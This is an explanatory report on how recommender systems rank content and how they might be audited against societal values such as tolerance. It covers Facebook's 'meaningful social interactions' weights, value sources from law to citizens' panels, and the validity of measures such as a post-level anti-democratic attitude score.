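# Auditing recommender systems against societal values

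## How recommender systems rank content and what an audit of them is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a larger pool. Social media feeds, video sites, news apps, music services and online shops all use them. Unlike a search engine, a recommender system doesn't need a query. The order matters because people rarely get far down the list. Instagram users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, according to company figures cited in Arvind Narayanan's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

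Governments, researchers and some of the companies that run recommender systems now ask whether these systems respect societal values. Those are things a society considers good for its common life, such as tolerance or public health, as distinct from what one user wants at a given moment. An audit tries to determine from evidence whether a system respects them. It has to start with how the system ranks content, because values enter the system through the ranking, if they enter at all.

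### From a pool of posts to a feed

The social network X has published the code of its For You feed, and the accompanying documentation (X, 2026) describes a fairly typical sequence. When a user opens the app, the system looks up what they recently liked, replied to and shared, and which accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, some from followed accounts and some from accounts the user doesn't follow. The first group consists of recent posts, and a model finds the second by comparing a numerical profile of the user with numerical profiles of posts. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. On the big platforms this stage leaves a few hundred candidates, and Narayanan notes that speed matters more than accuracy here.

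A model then estimates the probability that the user will like, reply to, repost, click on or linger over each remaining post. X's model also estimates the probability that the user will mute or block the author, report the post or mark it as uninteresting. These estimates rest almost entirely on past behaviour. Narayanan describes the underlying question as how similar users engaged with similar posts.

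The system then scores each post with a weighted sum of the predictions and sorts the posts by score. X then lowers the score of repeated posts by one author, so that a prolific account does not fill the screen, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and gore.

Engagement-based ranking orders items by the predicted chance that a user will click, watch, like, share or comment. Engagement helps platforms choose which post to show a user at a given moment, because every post shown produces an immediate record of whether the user reacted. Platforms' other goals, such as revenue and long-term user retention, don't help with that choice.

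### What the weights do

For a user *u* and a post *i*, the core of the score is

score(*u*, *i*) = Σₐ *w*ₐ × P(*a* | *u*, *i*)

where *a* runs over the possible actions (like, comment, reshare and so on), P(*a* | *u*, *i*) is the predicted probability that the user takes that action on seeing the post, and *w*ₐ is the weight the company gives to the action. Machine learning supplies the probabilities. The weights are a decision.

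The table compares two invented posts, one showing a neighbour's photograph of a repaired playground and one that accuses a local politician of corruption without proof. For each post, it gives the predicted number of each action per thousand showings to similar users, and the score per thousand showings under two sets of weights. A like counts for 1 in both sets, while a comment or reshare counts for 2 in one set and 30 in the other.

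| Post | Likes | Comments | Reshares | Score at weight 2 | Score at weight 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground photograph | 20 | 1 | 1 | 24 | 80 |
| Accusation | 5 | 4 | 2 | 17 | 185 |

The photograph ranks first with the low weight, but the accusation ranks first by a wide margin with the high weight, even though users' behaviour and the model's predictions are the same. The order flips once the common weight for comments and reshares passes 3.75. An engineer who raises that weight from 3 to 4 has therefore chosen, knowingly or not, what kind of post people will see first.

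The formula that Twitter (now X) published in 2023 weighted user actions very unequally. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a like as much as half a retweet, according to a reading that NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*. The company revised the published file soon afterwards. An unsigned blog post from JOPR, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, gives the weights in X's current code as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report, but these figures would need checking against the code. The post correctly points out that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, so one actual report does not cancel 468 likes. Reports are rare, and a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score.

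### Why leaving values out is not neutral

X's engineers write that they have removed every hand-engineered feature and let the model learn relevance from user behaviour. Platforms face accusations of bias from all political sides, and a company that takes no view on which content deserves attention seems harder to accuse. Narayanan accepts this argument but thinks such neutrality fails in practice. Accounts with large audiences gain more reach (the top 1% of authors on Twitter received 80% of tweet views), users' prejudices about whom to listen to enter the training data, and people who learn to provoke reactions do better than people who don't.

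The choice of what to count matters as much as the weights. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, and misleading thumbnails spread across the site. It then switched to expected watch time, which has its own bias. Edelson (2025) observes in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that people cut short intense experiences, pleasant or not, so a platform that maximises viewing time tends to favour low-intensity material.

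A recommender system has to rely on some idea of what is good, even if only by default. Even a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, gives more space to an account that posts every hour than to one that posts weekly, and popular accounts keep their advantage. Giving the system a list of things to avoid is not enough either. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that a news recommender with a rule against falsehood still has to choose among all the true stories, and the rule doesn't help with that choice.

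### Behaviour, stated wishes and the common good

Suppose a user swipes past a video in which a doctor reminds people to get a flu shot, then watches an angry rant to the end. An engagement-based system infers that the user prefers rants. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. Asked the next morning, the same user might regret the rant and say they would like more health information from doctors, which is a stated preference. Neither preference reflects the interests of other people. Because flu spreads, they have a stake in whether the reminder reaches this user, even if the user sincerely never wants to see it again.

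Users' behaviour, their stated preferences and a society's values are different targets, and a feed can hit one while missing another. Platforms rely on behaviour partly because they have so much data on it. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-up or surveys because the viewing record was orders of magnitude larger. But what people watch on impulse is weak evidence of what they would choose on reflection. The study *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm picked for them. Ranking by stated preference instead reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but could also reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already share. So a system could give users more of what they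 say they want and still do badly by a society that values contact across political lines.

Facebook once tried to measure something closer to the third target. Narayanan recounts that in early 2021 it surveyed users on whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained models on the answers. Posts with a wide reach were more often bad for the world. A first model that demoted them worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker version. Even here, Facebook had no account of what makes a post good for the world. It relied on users' judgments and limited their influence on ranking when app use fell.

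### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented case of a company stating a value and then ranking by something else is Facebook's. In January 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from "helping you find relevant content" to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). He cited research finding that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

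A ranking formula cannot take "meaningful" as an input, so it needs a measurable substitute. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, said in Facebook's announcement that the system would predict which posts users might want to interact with their friends about and rank those higher. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, gives the point values used. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned thirty. Multipliers adjusted these points for how closely the people involved were connected. The points did not depend on whether a comment was a condolence or an insult, and the angry-face emoji was worth as much as any other, as The Hill reported in *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents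 show*.

Facebook's second motive was that likes, comments and reshares had been falling through 2017. Rachel Metz of CNN Business reports that the company drew up the new metric quickly that December in response. The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and users found posts from close contacts more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

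The company's data scientists nevertheless concluded that the heavy weight on reshares made angry voices louder. Misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and many users surveyed that summer said their feeds had got worse. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. The party was explaining its own behaviour, and publishers who complained had lost traffic, so both may have had reason to blame the change. As Facebook's spokesman said, partisan division in the United States also long predates the platform. This evidence doesn't isolate the weights' effect on society, but it shows that Facebook's own staff thought the proxy, the countable measure used in place of the value, no longer tracked that value.

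Facebook only partly fixed its ranking formula. According to Narayanan's reading of the leaked documents, it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020 but left the weight of comments far above everything else. He suspects that this again favoured divisive posts, which tend to draw comments, though no public evidence settles it.

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, treated the Facebook change as one instance of a wider pattern. They borrowed the term alignment from artificial intelligence research, where it means getting a system to act on the values of those it serves. For recommenders, they defined the task as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. They found that companies usually proceed in three steps. Companies identify a concept, such as clickbait or healthy conversation; operationalise it by finding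 a concrete way to detect it, usually a model trained on labelled examples; and adjust the ranking to show more or less of it. Their main criticism was that this work is reactive. Companies take up one problem at a time, often after it has spread, and first notice the problems visible to the designers and their friends. Stray and colleagues wanted to involve affected people from the start and give more weight to considered judgement, for instance by showing users a summary of their past month's viewing and asking whether they are happy with it.

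### What an audit consists of

An audit has a criterion, evidence and a verdict. The criterion is the standard the auditor judges the system against. One criterion might be that a feed should give posts hostile to a religious minority no more exposure than a chronological feed from the same accounts would. The evidence might be a month of both feeds from several hundred volunteers, with the hostile posts counted in each. The verdict is the auditor's judgement that the system meets the criterion, that it fails, or that the evidence is inconclusive. A study that only reports how many hostile posts a feed contains provides evidence, but it is not an audit because it has no criterion or verdict.

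The choice of criterion alone can decide the outcome of an audit. Facebook's 2018 change passed when judged by engagement, but the same internal documents point to a failure, or at least a serious warning, when it is judged by the well-being Zuckerberg had announced as its purpose.

A company that audits itself can see all of its code, weights, models and experiment results, but it can also ignore what it finds. In 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a Facebook team working on false and divisive content, proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares. She wrote to colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the meaningful-interactions metric.

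An outside firm that the company pays has some distance from such decisions, and the EU's Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to commission audits of this kind. The firm still depends on its client for its fee and much of the data. A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, but its criterion has to come from the law, which may contain little about tolerance, for example. Independent researchers can use any criterion they can defend, and they can publish what they find. Their main limitation is a lack of access, so they tend to carry out black-box audits, in which the auditor sees a system's inputs and outputs but not its code or internal data.

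Published code only partly closes that gap. After the 2023 release, Narayanan wrote in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* that outsiders still could not tell why a given tweet had reached a given user, because Twitter had withheld the trained models and the user data, and even the weights were in a separate file. X's May 2026 update goes further by including a trained model that anyone can run, but the model is a miniature and comes without the engagement histories of the users whose feeds an auditor would want to explain.

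## Where an auditor can take the values from

An auditor who asks whether a feed respects tolerance needs a definition of tolerance. If the auditor makes one up, the company can reply that its feed has only failed to match a researcher's opinions. The value has to come from someone with a better claim to decide, and the possible sources range from parliaments to citizens drawn by lot. Some of them provide a rule that an auditor could apply as written, while others do little more than name the value.

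### Law, human rights and state values

The obvious first source is law, because legislatures have an authority that researchers lack. Human rights treaties add standards that many countries share. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of expression and requires states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. An auditor can use that definition as a criterion and fail a feed that recommends posts containing such advocacy.

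This criterion covers little of what a feed shows. Most contempt for a minority falls short of incitement, and ranking mostly involves choosing among lawful posts. The treaty also binds states rather than companies, and the United States ratified it with a reservation that the hatred clause does not require it to restrict free speech. Lawmakers can ask for more than legality. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest platforms to assess risks to areas such as civic discourse and public health. But such a law doesn't define what counts as harm in those areas, so someone else has to.

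China's government has written values into its rules for recommender systems, which took effect in March 2022 and are available in English in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to spread "positive energy". Article 11 lists where content that fits those values should appear, including front pages, hot search terms, topic lists and pop-up windows. Four state bodies issued the rules, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, coordinates their enforcement. Companies whose services can sway public opinion must file a self-assessment of their algorithms and undergo a security assessment.

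An auditor working from these articles would know which parts of a service to inspect, but not how to judge them against the values. Article 1 cites the socialist core values, an official list of twelve that includes equality, harmony and patriotism. No article explains how to tell whether a video conforms to them, or how many conforming videos a front page needs, so officials can set the standard themselves as they inspect a company. Other duties are much easier to check. For example, companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and a company that refuses to correct a breach faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The provisions set no fine of their own for breaches of Articles 6 and 11, but refer officials to other laws.

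The 2022 provisions were still among the current rules in April 2026, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Han Kun. MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) reports that on 3 July 2026 the regulator published a draft revision of the older and more general Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services, which would expand them from 27 articles to 94. According to World Journal's *中國互聯網新規 納管境外對象*, Article 61 of the draft would require recommender systems to have a mechanism for "value guidance" and to show content with a mainstream value orientation in hot searches and rankings, and Article 3 places internet services under the leadership of the Communist Party. The draft is therefore clearer about who decides the values, but World Journal's account gives no test for whether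 content has a mainstream value orientation.

Some Chinese regulation is more specific. In January 2026 the same regulator issued a trial "negative list" of practices it wanted to curb on delivery, ride-hailing and shopping platforms. Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* reports that several of the platforms then promised not to allocate orders by a rider's gender or age, and not to charge customers different prices for the same product based on their spending records. An inspector can test the second promise, but not "positive energy", by comparing two accounts that differ only in purchase history.

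### Theories and lists of values

News recommenders raise the narrower question of what citizens of a democracy need from the news. Natali Helberger, a media law scholar, argued in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019) that the answer depends on one's theory of democracy. On a liberal theory, the state and the press should leave people free to pursue their own interests, so a good recommender helps readers find what they want and protects their privacy. On a participatory theory, citizens have to take part in public affairs, so the recommender should show them the issues that concern everyone, whether or not they would have clicked. Deliberative theorists want citizens to reason with one another, so the recommender should present opposing views side by side in a civil tone. Critical theorists reply that demands for civility tend to silence people with good reason to be angry,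 and they want a recommender to give marginalised voices extra prominence.

An auditor with a deliberative criterion might mark a news app down for putting a furious column by a member of a persecuted minority at the top, while one with a critical criterion might mark the app down for burying it. Helberger's typology makes that disagreement explicit before the audit begins and gives the auditor reasons that a publisher can debate. It doesn't determine which theory a given publisher or country should adopt, and it fits a newspaper's app better than a feed that mixes politics with holiday photographs and recipes.

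Psychologists have approached values from the other end, by asking what people in many countries in fact care about. The best-known result is the theory of basic human values that Shalom Schwartz first set out in 1992 with ten values. He and his colleagues refined it in 2012 into 19, using questionnaires from about 6,000 people in ten countries. Respondents read short descriptions of a person, such as someone to whom it is important to listen to people who are different, and rate how much that person is like them. The 19 values are:

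- self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation and hedonism
- achievement, power over people, power through resources and face (one's public image)
- personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity and humility
- caring for one's close circle, being dependable to that circle, concern for equality and justice, protection of nature and tolerance

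Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Values that people tend to rate alike are next to each other, because one action can often serve both, and conflicting values are on opposite sides. The circle has two broad oppositions. Openness to change is opposite conservation, which covers security, tradition and conformity, and self-enhancement through power and achievement is opposite concern for others. Hedonism, face and humility are on the borders between these regions. Tolerance, which Schwartz defines as acceptance and understanding of people different from oneself, is opposite power over people.

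An auditor who plans to measure only tolerance can use the circle to see which 18 other values the audit would leave out, and which of them a feed might show less of if it promoted tolerance more strongly. The second use needs some care, because the circle describes how people's priorities vary together, and a single post can still express two opposed values.

Schwartz's theory describes what individuals consider important in their own lives, but it doesn't supply a norm. A society's values may differ from the average of its members' priorities, and Schwartz developed a separate theory for comparing cultures. Surveys show little disagreement about which values matter most. Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported in 2001 that people in most countries they studied rated benevolence, self-direction and universalism (which includes tolerance) above power. But an auditor could not use even a unanimous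 ranking to determine how much hostility toward outsiders is too much.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, by Stray and colleagues, provides a list of values made specifically for recommender systems. They defined values as what a person or group considers important in life, and started from four existing collections: a survey of AI ethics documents, a large BBC study of its audience, a set of well-being measures and an engineering standard for ethical design. About 40 people then discussed the draft at a workshop. Of the 29 who stated their background, 14 came from civil society, eight from industry and seven from universities. Almost all worked in the United States, so the organisers added material from feminist ethics of care, African philosophy and a global list of virtues. Stray and colleagues merged and edited the result into 32 entries under six themes, from usefulness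 and well-being to public discourse and safety.

In that list, tolerance appears under public discourse, in the same entry as constructive discourse. The list is more practical than Schwartz's because an appendix gives each value example indicators and design changes that could promote it. The paper also describes conflicts between values. For example, a platform that infers from a user's behaviour that she may be ill could offer help early, but doing so would intrude on her privacy. According to the paper, some entries, such as transparency and accountability, matter mostly because they serve other values, so an auditor who weights every entry equally would count some things twice.

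Stray and colleagues did not claim that their values were universal, and their process would not support that claim because experts chose the values. Eight of the 22 authors worked at Meta, Google, Spotify or Adobe, so they knew how real systems work but also had a stake in what the list would demand. An earlier version discussed the values under five themes. The published version added a sixth, societal values, covering progress, labour, tradition, environmental sustainability and duty. This addition suggests that product experts can easily start from the individual user rather than society. The list also gives the values no weights, so an auditor setting a pass mark again faces the problem of combining conflicting rankings.

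### Company promises and users' wishes

An auditor can avoid the charge of imposing values by holding a company to its own, since the company can hardly object to a standard it chose. Facebook's promise of more meaningful social interactions was one such standard. Community guidelines, which set out what a platform will remove or demote, provide more detailed criteria.

If an auditor takes the values from a company's own guidelines, the company can rewrite them the week before the audit. A company that promises only "relevant content" also passes more easily than one that promises tolerance, so regular audits against promises would encourage companies to promise less. In *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, a paper for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Withrow and Weissmann (2025) observe that deciding whether a post breaks a site's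 terms often takes judgement, so a regulator who enforces the terms ends up substituting its own reading for the company's.

Users are the other party with a direct claim to decide. Their stated preferences are the natural source, but someone has to elicit them in a form an auditor can use. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried this with Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news in the first task but gave that category at most one coin in the second. They classified news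 as low quality based on ratings of its publishers, mainly by the company NewsGuard.

Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more. In a second stage, 20 of them gave hour-long interviews. Each chose one of three invented users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative), described the values that should guide that person's feed, and then ranked or discarded 15 posts. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ordered the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled it even less than random orderings did. Interviewees most often mentioned balance and trustworthiness, along with sensitivity, educational worth and relevance. Only five mentioned entertainment.

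The study cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded the four people who did not have one. Its finding on political diversity is also weak. The participants' feeds mixed left and right about as much as the engagement feed did, which Kim and colleagues take to suggest that ranking by stated preference need not create echo chambers. But they had deliberately made the pool of posts politically mixed, and people may be more broad-minded when choosing posts for a stranger, with an interviewer watching, than when choosing for themselves. The earlier study of Twitter, which asked users about tweets from their own timelines, found more cause for concern.

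Two of the 20 people interviewed decided to think like a company and ranked posts to keep people on the site. Two others wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which outlets were reliable, and accidentally produced something close to the engagement feed. So people can sincerely hold a value and be unable to recognise the posts that serve it. An auditor might do better to ask users which values matter and have someone else classify the posts.

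The invented users also made participants ask what somebody else ought to see, which the researchers partly intended. Answering that question is closer to making a judgement about society than listing one's own tastes is. One participant hesitated over a post that was accurate but that they thought would stir up hatred between the parties.

### Panels of citizens

Citizens' panels exist to make that kind of judgement. Organisers choose members by lot, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. Members read balanced briefing material, question experts who disagree with one another, talk in small groups with a moderator and then vote or write recommendations. Stray and colleagues mention deliberation among the ways to consult the people a recommender affects, including those who never use it. Meta tried the method with Stanford University's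 Deliberative Democracy Lab in December 2022, when about 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality.

A panel can give an auditor a considered answer to a specific question, which most other sources lack. If a panel is asked whether a feed should recommend lawful posts that mock a religious minority to people who do not follow the author, and it says no, the auditor has a rule. But whoever writes the question can strongly influence the answer. Meta chose the topic of its forum and remained free to ignore the result. If a panel of 100 splits 60 to 40, chance in the draw alone gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so a second panel could have split almost evenly. A minority that makes up 2% of the country also gets only about two of the 100 seats, even when the question is how other people should treat that minority.

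### The argument against a single standard

All these sources except the wishes of individual users lead to one standard for everybody's feed. Some American scholars think regulators should abandon such standards. Daphne Keller, a lawyer who works on platform regulation at Stanford, made the case in *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021). Cen, Mądry and Shah developed it into a proposal for audits in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023). Withrow and Weissmann reach a similar conclusion from a broader distrust of regulation.

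Part of the case is legal, because Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post, and the First Amendment limits what lawmakers can demand instead. If Congress ordered platforms to remove misinformation, a cautious company would delete many true posts to avoid legal action, since people disagree about what misinformation is and no detector is perfect. The Supreme Court objected to this kind of effect in 1959, when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books they had not read. Keller argues that an order to demote posts rather than delete them would meet the same objection.

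In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent disputes over Texas and Florida laws on content moderation back to the lower courts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that platforms make "expressive choices" when they use their own guidelines to select and order posts, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. The majority expressly left aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, without any content standards of the platform's own. Engagement-based ranking in its purest form is such a feed. Withrow and Weissmann conclude that to regulate algorithms is to regulate speech, which goes further than the opinion does.

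These limits apply to what American governments may compel, so a university can judge a feed by any standard and publish its conclusions. Withrow and Weissmann also object to compulsory audits, such as those in a Massachusetts bill on feeds for minors, because companies that expect regulators to act on the findings may restrict lawful speech in advance.

The second objection is that fixed standards fail easily. Cen and colleagues give the example of a rule that half of each user's election posts must lean left and half right. Such a rule makes little sense in a country with six parties, and even in the United States it would need revision whenever an issue stopped dividing people into left and right. Even a filter that is right 99.9% of the time would make 350,000 mistakes a day on a platform with 350 million daily uploads. Withrow and Weissmann note that filters for neo-Nazi material have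 caught history teachers' archive footage.

Finally, a binding standard transfers the choice of values from a company to officials, and users have no more say than before. In 2021 Senator Amy Klobuchar proposed a bill to make platforms liable in some cases for promoting health misinformation and to have the Secretary of Health and Human Services define the term. By September 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr. held that office, and Klobuchar was publicly attacking his statements on vaccines. If her bill had passed, he would have had the authority to decide what counted as misinformation about vaccines.

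Cen and colleagues would instead judge each person's feed against a baseline based on that person's own choices, such as a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. Their audit tests whether the platform's ranking departs from that baseline enough to change what a user would believe or do, so nobody has to define good content. Keller argues that an author who loses readers under such a rule has little ground for complaint, because the readers chose not to listen.

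### What user choice leaves out

This approach leaves out people who are affected by feeds they did not choose. In one town, several thousand residents might follow accounts that spread rumours about a local mosque. A chronological feed would show them the rumours, so a platform that shows them just as many would pass the audit. The worshippers have no part in the test, and some may not use the platform at all.

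Keller accepts that such rules would not stop people from choosing lawful but harmful content, and asks whether the law should prevent platforms from giving us trash if our behaviour shows that we want it. The study of young adults gives one reason to doubt that behaviour shows this, since its participants' behaviour was a poor guide to what they said they wanted. A stronger reply is that her question concerns people whose choices harm themselves. It is a good argument against paternalism, but it does not apply when the people harmed are the worshippers.

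Cen and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a user-driven rule alone is unlikely to prevent an outcome that all lawmakers consider undesirable, and they recommend other rules alongside it. This is a large concession for an audit of societal values, because effects on other people are a main reason for having one. A baseline built from users' choices can show whether a company has overridden those choices. But to judge whether the feed is fair to the worshippers, the auditor needs a criterion that the followers of those accounts did not set. A criterion taken from a law, or from a panel that includes the worshippers, is more legitimate than one the auditor chooses.

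## Turning a value into something that can be counted

Suppose a citizens' panel that includes the worshippers decides that feeds should respect tolerance. The auditor now has a criterion with some authority, but nobody can see tolerance in a feed the way they can see a like count. Social scientists call such a quality a construct, which people have to infer from observable indicators. Turning tolerance into a number takes a series of decisions, and a company that dislikes the audit's result can challenge any of them.

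### From a word to a number

An auditor first has to define tolerance in a way that can be measured. Schwartz's definition describes an attitude, but an auditor of feeds mostly has posts to work with. A workable definition might be that a feed fails to respect tolerance to the extent that it exposes people to contempt for a religious minority. This leaves out part of tolerance, because a feed that never mentioned Muslims would score perfectly without helping people understand them.

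The auditor then divides the construct into dimensions. Contempt might include insults, false accusations, demands to exclude people from jobs or housing, and threats. Each dimension needs an indicator, such as whether a trained reader finds a demand for exclusion in the post. Counting users' reports would take less work, but the count would also rise if the mosque's opponents coordinated to report its posts.

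The auditor's choice of unit and threshold can change which feed looks worse. For example, two feeds might each have 1,000 users who see 100 posts a day, with 1,000 hostile posts per feed. In the first feed, every user sees one hostile post, while in the second, 20 users see 50 each and the rest see none. Measured by post, both feeds are 1% hostile. Measured by the share of users who see more than ten hostile posts a day, the second feed is worse, at 2% compared with 0%. Measured by the share who see any hostile post, the first is worse, at 100% compared with 2%. An auditor worried about long runs of hostile posts would use the session, meaning one sitting with the app, as the unit.

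Finally, someone has to combine the dimension scores into one score. A plain sum can rank a post with several mild insults above a post with one credible threat. Taking the highest score on any dimension avoids that, but then a post that is bad in four ways scores no worse than a post that is equally bad in one.

### Reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the social sciences' tests for such measures into computing. They argue that many harms come from a mismatch between the concept a system is meant to measure and what it measures. In one of their examples, American health-care software selected patients for extra help by predicting the cost of their care, assuming that cost reflects need. Because Black patients had poorer access to care, their care had cost less than that of white patients with the same needs. In one such model, only 18%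 of the patients selected were Black.

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when repeated, and it has construct validity to the degree that it captures the intended construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity. These problems need different fixes. According to *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), the theory behind an unreliable measure may be sound and need only better indicators, while an invalid measure may work well for some other construct.

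Jacobs and Wallach concentrate on test-retest reliability, which means that a measure gives the same result at different times if the construct has not changed. This is hard to establish for news recommenders. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) analysed logs from Microsoft's news site. Over six days, one personalised recommender gave 31% of its top five places to news and 13% to sport. On another day, the figures were 21% and 28%. An auditor who had sampled only that day would have reported a tilt towards sport, although the most likely cause is a change in the day's events.

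Validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. One of these, face validity, is how plausible the results look at first sight. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score had poor face validity because an insulting comment could earn the same thirty points as a condolence.

Content validity requires a measure to cover the whole construct and nothing else. Vrijenhoek and colleagues wanted to know how often minority voices appeared in recommended news, and their software counted any named person without a Wikipedia page as a minority voice. This rule counts a well-known imam as a majority voice and an unknown member of the majority as a minority voice. The researchers called it largely oversimplified.

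A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with established measures of the same construct. Computer scientists usually measure diversity by intra-list distance, the average dissimilarity between the items in a list. When dissimilarity was based on the articles' wording, a recommender that picked the most-clicked articles was clearly the least diverse of five on the Microsoft data. But when Vrijenhoek and colleagues compared the political figures in each list with those in all the available articles, the same recommender came third. The disagreement does not show which measure is flawed, though a list about football, gardening and film stars would score high on intra-list distance without covering any politics.

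A measure has hypothesis validity if its results support well-founded expectations about the construct. Readers given personalised lists would be expected to share fewer stories than readers given lists of the most popular ones. On a scale where 1 means that two readers share no stories, the popularity-based recommender scored 0.892, but two of the four personalised ones scored slightly lower, at 0.884 and 0.887. This is probably because each list could draw only on articles the site had already shown that user, so even the "most popular" lists differed between readers.

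Consequential validity concerns what happens once people use the measure. Facebook's points gave parties and publishers a reason to post differently, as the Polish party's staff described. Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn that outsiders could also learn to exploit diversity measures, and that a publisher could adopt them merely as a formality.

A measure lacks discriminant validity when it also picks up some other construct, and it lacks predictive validity when it fails to predict things that should be related to the construct. One otherwise careful attempt to score posts for their effect on democracy may lack both.

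### A score for anti-democratic attitudes

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, took their construct from political science instead of inventing one. An earlier study of 32,059 people had tested 25 ways of strengthening Americans' democratic attitudes, and had measured anti-democratic attitudes with eight variables:

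- partisan animosity, or dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices, such as closing polling stations where the other party is strong
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- social distrust, or distrust of people in general
- social distance, or reluctance to have personal contact with the other party's supporters
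- biased evaluation of politicised facts

The earlier study measured what people think. Jia and colleagues needed to measure posts, so two members of the team read them and predicted how far each post would promote each attitude in its readers.

Researchers collected 10,000 political posts from public Facebook pages from January 2023 and sampled 405 with varied levels of engagement. Two raters scored each post on eight variables, from 1 (no sign of the attitude) to 3 (a strong sign), giving a total between 8 and 24. Their agreement on the total was 0.895 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is strong evidence that the raters scored consistently, but they would also agree if both applied the same faulty rule.

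The written rules have a fault of this kind, because they measure heated language as well as hostility to democracy. "Emotion or exaggeration" is a factor in all eight variables, and name-calling is a factor in six. A post that calls the other party's voters idiots in capital letters, but proposes nothing, would get 3 for animosity, for opposition to cooperation and for distrust, and at least 2 for most of the rest, for a total of at least 18. A calm post that recommends closing polling stations in the other party's districts is harder to score. For undemocratic practices, the rules give 2 for anger or insults without support for such a practice and 3 for support combined with both, but they give no score for calm support. Even with a generous 3 for that variable, the calm post totals about 11, so it may rank as better than the first post despite being more dangerous.

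The raters seem to have been stricter than their rules. In a test set of 200 posts, they gave 99% the lowest mark for undemocratic practices, which would be surprising if they had given every exaggeration a 2. By that stricter standard, the insult might lose a couple of points but would still score well above the calm proposal. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice, and suggest balancing this score against other values.

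Their first experiment tested whether the score matters for readers. In March 2023 they randomly assigned 1,380 American supporters of the two main parties to one of seven conditions. Six groups each read 60 political posts in a mock feed:

- ranked by engagement
- in chronological order
- balanced between left and right
- ranked with high-scoring posts at the bottom
- ranked by engagement, with high-scoring posts replaced by pro-democratic ones
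- ranked by engagement, with high-scoring posts blurred behind warnings

The seventh group saw no feed. Everyone then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, and the researchers reversed the scores so that higher numbers meant more animosity.

Animosity averaged 78.7 after the engagement-based feed and 73.3 after the feed that put high-scoring posts at the bottom. The standardised difference was 0.25, which is small by the usual conventions but statistically significant. Replacing the posts had a similar effect (0.20). Both effects came mainly from people with weak party loyalties. Neither change reduced satisfaction or time spent. The warnings had no clear effect on animosity but made participants feel that the platform threatened free speech.

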